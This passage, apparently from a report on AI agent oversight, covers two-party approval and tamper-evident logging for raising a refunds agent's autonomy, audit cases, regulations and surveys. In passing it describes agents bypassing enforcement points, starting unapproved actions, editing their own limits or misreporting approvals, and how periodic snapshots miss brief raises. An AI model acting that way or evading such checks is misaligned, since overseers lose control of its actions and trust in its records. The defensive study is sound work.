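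The company also has to show that its reconciliation can detect an unrecorded raise. Shaw's weakened database likewise showed that the checker could detect a loss when there was one. Once a quarter, somebody outside the team could widen a dummy agent's permissions without logging the change. If the next reconciliation doesn't report it, clean results for the real agents are little evidence that no raise went unrecorded.

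### The March claim in five cases

**All the records agree.** The log shows the raises of 8 and 24 March. Each has two valid signatures on the same request, and the permissions changed only after both people had signed. The identity system, the cloud provider and the payment provider show no other raise, and every refund fits the level in force at the time. These records support the claim, provided they cover every route by which an agent could gain authority. If the supplier can change the refund software on its own servers, the company also needs the supplier's change record or its own tests from March.

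**A raise has one signature.** The enforcement point restored Level 3 on 24 March, but only the team lead had signed the request. The approval system's records are complete for the period in which the head could have signed, and they show no signature from the head. This contradicts the claim, even if every other raise followed the rules and other records are missing. A signature added on 25 March would not change that. The enforcement point should have rejected the grant, so the company has a second fault to investigate.

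An emergency raise would contradict the claim too, since it has one signature by design. If the company wants to say it followed its own rules, it should claim that every raise had both authorisations or met the emergency rule, and report the number of emergencies.

The cloud provider's record shows that the administrator changed a permission on 17 March, but the log has no matching entry. This does not prove that the raise was unauthorised, because the log might have lost the entry, so the auditor looks for a signed request in the approval system. If the approval system's records are complete and contain no such request, the claim is contradicted. If the change affected a role that several programs share, and nobody can establish whether the refunds agent could use that role, the claim stays undecidable.

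**The approval records for a day are lost.** Suppose both approvers are said to have signed the request for the 8 March raise on 5 March, but a storage fault destroyed the approval system's records for 5 March. The approvers may still have signed, so it would be a mistake to report either a violation or support for the claim.

In this company's design, the log entry for the raise contains copies of both signatures. The auditor can check them against the approvers' public keys and the text of the request, even though the copies came from a different system. If the log contained only the request number, the auditor could not reach a verdict. Either way, Zhao and colleagues would report the lost records as a separate fault. Without consequences for lost records, a company would have a reason to lose some.

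On 23 March, when the agent should have been at Level 2, somebody switched it to Level 3 at 14:07 and back at 14:17. In those ten minutes, the agent could have sent its entire $5,000 daily allowance.

Suppose the company checks the agent's settings once an hour, at a random moment within the hour. The check catches the raise only if it happens during the ten minutes the raise lasts, so the probability is 10/60, or 1/6. Otherwise, the company would see Level 2 before and after the raise and notice nothing. A check at a fixed time could be worse, because anyone who knew the schedule could always avoid it. Checking every ten minutes would catch this raise but could miss one that lasted two minutes.

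An event record contains an entry for each change, so it would show both the raise at 14:07 and the lowering at 14:17. But the company has to make sure it is collecting events. AWS's *RecordingMode* describes two options in AWS Config, a service that tracks settings: continuous and daily recording. Continuous recording captures every change. Daily recording keeps only the most recent state from the past 24 hours, and only if it differs from the last one recorded, so a ten-minute raise would leave no trace. AWS (2023) presented the daily option as a way to reduce volume and cost, which is reasonable for settings that change constantly but not for an agent's permissions.

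An auditor with complete event and approval records can see that the ten-minute raise contradicts the claim. If the auditor has only hourly snapshots, they can't tell whether the claim is true unless a snapshot was taken during the raise, and they would be wrong to treat thirty-one days of clean snapshots as support for it. Snapshots are still worth keeping alongside the event record because they can reveal a lasting change that is missing from it.

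### What to do after a mismatch

The supervisor should lower the agent's level as soon as a mismatch suggests an unauthorised raise, without waiting to learn the cause. For the change of 17 March, the supervisor also has to cancel the payment key with the provider, because the agent can now bypass the enforcement point.

An investigator who had no part in the change should then copy the records before anyone reinstalls software or repairs a setting, hash the copies, and send the hashes to the accountant. The records include the log and its anchors, the approval system's records, the cloud and payment records, the agent's instructions and stored memory, and the enforcement point's settings. The cloud provider's 90-day limit makes this urgent if the raise is already two months old.

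Next, the company has to list what the agent did at the wrong level. If it discovers the change of 17 March on 1 April, the agent has had the key for fifteen days. Suppose the payment provider's records show 604 refunds in that time, but the enforcement point passed only 600. The other four bypassed it, and somebody has to check each of them against the order and the returned goods. They also have to check the 600 against the level in force, in case the enforcement point was faulty too.

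Payments are easier to check, because the provider has a reason to record every one. If the same change let the agent read customers' addresses, the company may be unable to tell which ones it read. AWS's event history covers management events, such as a change of permission, but customers have to turn on logging for data events, such as reading a stored file. If that logging was off in March, the company can't recover the month's data events and would have to assume that the agent read everything it could reach.

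To establish who or what made the change, an investigator usually starts with the account named in the event record, but more than one person or agent may have been able to use that account. The administrator may have made the change, a colleague may have borrowed the login, or an agent with access to the administrator's session may have made it while carrying out a task. In one of Zhao and colleagues' invented cases, a mail gateway shows an email from an account that the agent shares with people, and the auditor cannot tell who sent it. The investigator can compare the time of the change with sign-in records, the device used, the agent's activity and the supplier's releases. Giving each agent its own account would make this much easier.

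The agent's own account of events needs outside confirmation, and an AI system that reads the records can accept false passages as genuine. When Dai and colleagues asked a model what had happened in the 14 runs with an invented paragraph, it quoted the paragraph as the agent's report every time. When they asked directly whether the record was faithful, it flagged all 14. The direct question did not help with omissions, as the model called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. An investigator can use a model to find suspicious passages, but has to look for missing events in another system's records.

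Once the facts are clear, the company adds a new log entry that describes the unauthorised raise, when it began and ended, and how the company found it. Nobody should insert a backdated entry to make the log look complete. If the deployer and the supervisor still want the agent to have the wider permission, they can sign a request that takes effect from that point. The company should also block the method used to make the change and search earlier months for other changes made the same way.

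### What the records cannot settle

Even if all the records match, the signatures do not show what the head or the team lead understood when they signed. Interviewing them might help, but people remember their reasons imperfectly and have a stake in how they describe them.

The auditor also cannot rule out a raise that left no trace outside the systems the company controls. If the supplier briefly changed how its software treated small refunds, and no refund went out in those minutes, the payment records would look normal. Adding records from more systems narrows this gap, but each system records only the events that pass through it. Kernel-level records, for example, can show that a program opened a connection, but those used in *guardscope* do not include the data it sent.

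The same event can also be missing from several outside records. For example, an administrator who controls both the identity system and the company's copy of the cloud records could remove it from both. The auditor should therefore get the cloud and payment records directly from the providers. The auditor should also list the records behind a verdict of "supported", so that readers can judge which raises might not appear in them.

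## What laws and standards ask for, and what organisations do

The EU AI Act, the main European law on AI, requires human oversight and automatic logs for some AI systems, so a company covered by these requirements has to build much of what two-party authorisation and tamper-evident logging need. The Act does not require two people to approve an increase in an AI agent's autonomy level, and it does not list level changes among the events that a company must log.

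Other documents come closer to two-party authorisation and tamper-evident logs but are less binding. Federal agencies must follow a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST, but it is optional for most other organisations. Singapore's framework for AI agents is voluntary, and two Internet drafts on agents' permissions and logs are proposals that may still change.

### The EU AI Act

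The Act's rules on logging and oversight apply to high-risk systems. These are systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in some products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The refunds agent is probably not one of them. Suppose the company also has an agent that ranks job applicants, and wants to let it reject the weakest ones without a person's approval. That agent would almost certainly be high-risk.

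The company has time to prepare. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Its stated reasons are delays in standards and in national authorities' preparations. It did not change the wording of the articles on logging and oversight.

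High-risk systems in use before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is unclear whether raising an agent's autonomy level counts as such a change. Letting the recruitment agent reject applicants on its own might take only one new setting, but it greatly changes how the system affects them.

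**Logging.** The European Commission's *Article 12*, part of an online edition of the Act, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The log must cover events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after its sale and in daily operation. Raising an agent's autonomy level would arguably be such an event if it created a risk. But the Act's definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that the provider (the organisation that develops the system) planned for in its original assessment, so switching to a setting that the provider already offers may not count. Article 12 does not mention tampering, though Article 15 sets cybersecurity requirements.

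**Human oversight.** The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too readily, override its output and stop it. Oversight must suit the system's risks, context and level of autonomy. Oversight that is adequate for an agent that ranks applicants may be too weak for one that rejects them, which is a good legal reason to review oversight before every raise in autonomy. The article does not specify who must approve the raise.

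Article 14(5) does require two people, but for remote biometric identification. If a camera system matches a visitor's face to a list of people banned from a stadium, for example, nobody may act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a commentary on the Act, describes this as the only place where the law prescribes a specific number of people.

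The stadium therefore cannot let the system turn visitors away on its own, even if the system's deployer and supervisor both sign a request to allow it. The requirement has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law may consider the second check disproportionate. That exception covers many of the bodies most likely to use such systems.

For these systems, Article 12 also requires the log to identify the people who verified each result. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring an accountability log with two names in every entry. The names do not show that the two people checked separately. In Westbrook's hospital study, nurses seldom checked separately.

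**Keeping the logs.** Article 19, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the automatic system logs they control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system. Other laws, particularly those on personal data, can change the period.

Six months is short for an accountability log. If the agent rejected an applicant in January and the applicant complained in August, the company might already have lawfully deleted the logs. The two articles also cover only the logs that the AI system generates. The approvers' signatures and the cloud provider's record of permission changes come from other systems, so the Act may not require the company to keep the records an auditor would need to find an unlogged raise in the agent's autonomy level.

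Article 26 also requires the organisation to use a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions. If those instructions require a person to confirm every rejection, a raise that removes the confirmation would breach the Act, however many people had signed. Approvers could easily miss this limit, so they should read the instructions along with the list of settings.

The organisation must also assign oversight to people with enough competence, training and authority, but it can decide how to organise them, and a two-party rule is one permitted way. *EU AI Act human oversight* argues that overseers most often lack authority, because someone whose manager reviews every override as an exception does not really have it. By that reasoning, a team lead who has to justify each refusal to the head of the department would lack real authority.

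The Commission must issue guidelines on applying these requirements, including Articles 12, 14 and 26. The guidelines could settle whether the log must record a raise in an agent's autonomy level.

### NIST's security controls

NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, SP 800-53, describes both two-person approval and protected logs. NIST wrote it for information systems in general, but an agent's permissions are settings of such a system. NIST also publishes three baselines, or starting sets of controls, for systems where a failure would do low, moderate or high harm.

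| Control | What the organisation has to do | For the refunds agent | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-3(2), dual authorisation | Require two authorised people to approve the commands or actions it chooses | Put "raise an agent's level" on the list | None |
| AC-5, separation of duties | Identify duties that one person should not combine, and set access rights to match | Give the approval system and the log different administrators | Moderate and high |
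| AU-9, protection of audit information | Protect logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, change and deletion, and alert someone to any it detects | Keep the log out of reach of the agent and its administrators | All three |
| CM-5, access restrictions for change | Define, approve and enforce limits on who may change the system | Limit who can edit the grant or the enforcement point | All three |

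Dual authorisation is in none of the baselines, and neither is CM-5(4), which requires two people to approve changes to selected parts of a system. A federal agency could therefore apply every control in the high baseline and still let one administrator raise an agent's autonomy level. Cryptographic protection of logs, AU-9(3), is only in the high baseline, so many organisations will protect their logs with access rights alone, which give no protection against an administrator who holds them.

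NIST suggests rotating the people who give dual authorisation, to make collusion harder. This is difficult if the approvers are always the same deployer and supervisor, who are useful because they know the agent. A company that takes one signature from a list of managers and another from a list of team leads can rotate both approvers. NIST also warns organisations to consider the risk of requiring dual authorisation when public safety needs an immediate response, which is a reason to have an emergency route.

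NIST's 2026 drafts on AI cover related subjects. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, the initial public draft of NIST AI 300-1 covers documentation of datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work. A company could follow it fully and document the refunds agent's model well without documenting the approval rules around it. NIST AI 200-2, an initial draft on evaluation, warns that benchmarks often measure proxies. This is another reason to prefer evidence from the company's own refunds to a supplier's test scores when deciding whether to raise the agent's autonomy level.

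### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) calls it the world's first governance framework designed specifically for AI agents. The framework has four parts: assess and limit the risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and enable users to act responsibly.

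A grant with a ceiling limits risk in advance, and naming a deployer and supervisor makes it clear who is accountable. But companies can decline to follow the framework because it is guidance, as Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) makes clear in its launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

Declining does not remove the company's responsibility. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, whether they built or bought them. If the refunds agent were running in Singapore and caused losses, a signed grant and an intact log would help the company show that it had taken care, but they would help much less if they showed two people approving a limit that neither had examined.

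### The Internet drafts

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, but many drafts never become standards. If a working group adopts a draft, the group takes over the text and revises it, and the result may eventually become a standard.

The draft with the better standing covers how agents prove their identity and obtain permissions. Its July version is *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026). By September, the IETF's records showed that a working group had adopted this text and replaced it with its own draft, known as AIMS. In both versions, audit records "MUST be tamper-evident". The capitalised "MUST" marks a requirement for anyone who implements the draft but, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* explains, creates no legal duty.

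Both versions also state that a confirmation in an agent's interface is not by itself an authorisation. The draft builds on OAuth, a widely used system in which an authorisation server gives software limited permissions. Suppose the refunds agent asks in a chat window whether it may send $450, and a reviewer clicks "yes". The agent still has no authority to pay until the click leads to a grant from the authorisation server, for example after the reviewer approves a notification on their phone. Because the agent doesn't control the server, it can't gain authority by inventing or misreporting a click.

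In that example, one person approves. The draft leaves the choice of policy to each organisation, so it can be used with a two-party rule but does not require one. It is stricter about lowering an agent's authority, and requires a system to stop using any stored copy of a permission once it learns that the permission has been revoked. Shajari's version numbers address the same problem.

The draft's minimum audit record would not be enough for the accountability log. It covers the agent, the tool, the requested action, the decision and the time, along with any revocation and its cause. It has no separate item for a raise in autonomy level or for the people who approved it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* notes that the record also omits the details that determine an action's effect. For example, a record could show that the server allowed a refund without showing whether the amount was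 $20 or $2,000.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a detailed format for the records themselves. It is an individual draft from August 2026 and expires in February 2027 unless Sharif renews it. Sharif intends it to become a standard, but the IETF has not endorsed it.

The format links records in a hash chain, with optional signatures and outside timestamps. Its best feature is a field showing whether the system wrote the record before, during or after the action. The system must record a refusal before the action would have run, because a refusal recorded afterwards does not show that anything stopped the agent. For systems that are high-risk under the AI Act, the format also requires a record before any action that changes outside data or settings. A system that followed this rule would log an agent's attempt to edit its own limits before the edit took effect.

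The format has no required field for an autonomy level. Its "trust level", from L0 to L4, measures how well others have verified the agent's identity, so an agent could have the highest trust level and still need approval for every refund. When a company records an increase in autonomy, it would have to add the old and new settings and both approvers.

The program that writes the records may be the agent itself, which the refunds company should not allow. Each session begins a new chain whose first record contains no earlier hash, so somebody could delete a whole session without breaking a link. The company would notice the deletion only if it had an outside list of sessions, or anchors that covered all of them.

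A company also should not rely on the draft for its account of EU law. The draft gives August 2026 as the start of the logging duty, although the EU had published the postponement almost four weeks before the draft's date. It also cites Article 12(2) for a duty to follow recognised standards, but the article contains no such duty.

### How common the controls are

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), published in October, reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security managers. Seventy percent said their organisations had let AI make decisions and take actions that a person would have had to approve a year earlier. By the definition used here, these organisations had made at least one raise within a year. The figure does not mean that 70% let their agents act freely, and it does not show how many people approved each change.

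Only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. If the same people answered both questions, between 21% and 51% of them had given AI new authority without being able to audit everything it did. The minimum is 21% because the 70% who had given AI new authority and the 51% who could not audit everything add up to 121%.

The answers depend heavily on the wording. When asked whether they had visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, 84% of respondents said yes. But an organisation may have a dashboard that shows which systems an agent reaches and no record of what it did there. Even the stricter question was about agents' actions, not changes to their autonomy level, so the 49% may include organisations that log every refund but not the change that let the agent issue them without approval. The share with a tamper-evident log of level changes could be far lower.

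Three in four organisations surveyed reported at least one AI-related security problem or warning sign in the past year. About a quarter reported that an agent had started an action nobody approved, and similar shares reported connections made without security approval and access to data the agent should not have seen. The figures are self-reported, and respondents who cannot audit every action will have missed some incidents.

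The organisations also seem to rely on weaker controls than those they say they favour. Most agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. But only a quarter named an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, which put it last. Instructions and constraints built into the AI ranked near the top. Two signatures are of little use without that explicit definition, because the approvers have no exact settings to approve.

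Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio offers a plausible explanation in Zorz's article. He says limits are hard to define for a new agent and nobody wants to disrupt the work that made it useful, so organisations put off setting them until they understand the agent better, then rarely return to the task. Illumio sells software that restricts connections between systems to contain attacks, so it benefits if companies decide they need outside limits. His argument is still consistent with Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, where most active command-line users had found a way to stop the prompts. Those figures come from recorded use rather than a questionnaire, but they cover only developers using one product.

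Nandakumara also proposes making the business leader who approved the agent's use responsible for the outcome, and the head of security responsible for the agent's access limits and how quickly someone can stop it. For the refunds agent, this would replace the team lead's signature with one from outside the department. This has the same advantages and drawbacks as adding the financial controller, so the company could require the head of security's signature only for changes to credentials and ceilings, where security knowledge matters most.

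He adds that financial regulators in Britain and Australia already expect a named person to be accountable for AI outcomes. A bank can meet this expectation by naming one person, so the expectation gives it a reason to identify its deployer but not to require a second approver.

### What agent platforms provide

Existing products supply parts of the procedure. An administrator can turn off Claude Code's auto mode for the whole organisation, but if the same person can turn it back on alone, the company still needs a two-party rule for administrators. A company could apply the quorum rules in Microsoft's toolkit to changes in autonomy level, whereas approval through Slack and OpenShell requires only one person.

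A company can fill some of the gap with tools its developers already use. It can keep the agent's settings in a code repository and require two reviewers to approve every change. The enforcement point then loads only the version that both reviewers approved. Git, the software behind most repositories, includes the previous version's hash in each new version, so the history also works as a hash chain. The company can send the latest hash to its accountant.

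This is a good arrangement for a small company, but a repository administrator can often turn off the review rule, so changing that rule should also require a second person. The reviewers' approvals are usually entries in the hosting service's database, so an outsider has to trust the service unless the reviewers also sign with their own keys. Rules that a developer saves on a laptop never pass through the repository, so the company has to block them or collect them separately.

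### Requirements, mechanisms and gaps

| Requirement and its standing | Mechanism that meets it | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12: automatic event logs (binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028) | Entries from the enforcement point and log service | Level changes are not named, and the article does not require tamper evidence |
| AI Act, Article 14: effective human oversight (same dates) | A supervisor who can override and stop the agent | One person can still approve a raise |
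| AI Act, Article 14(5): two people confirm each biometric match (same dates) | Two separate, recorded decisions | The rule covers results, not settings, and has exceptions |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26: keep logs for six months (same dates) | Long-term storage of the log | Approval and cloud records may fall outside the duty |
| NIST AC-3(2) and CM-5(4): two people approve chosen actions or changes (optional additions) | Two signatures that the enforcement point checks | The organisation has to choose to include raises |
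| NIST AC-5 and AU-9: separate duties and protect logs (in federal baselines) | Different administrators, a hash chain and outside anchors | A protected log can still lack a raise |
| Singapore's framework: limit risks and make people accountable (voluntary) | A grant with a ceiling and named approvers | A company can decline to follow it |
| AIMS: tamper-evident records, and confirmations tied to a grant (working-group draft) | An anchored log and grants issued outside the agent | Minimum records omit amounts and approvers |
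| Agent Audit Trail: chained records, some written before the action (individual draft) | A log receipt before a raise takes effect | No required field for the autonomy level, and whole sessions can disappear |
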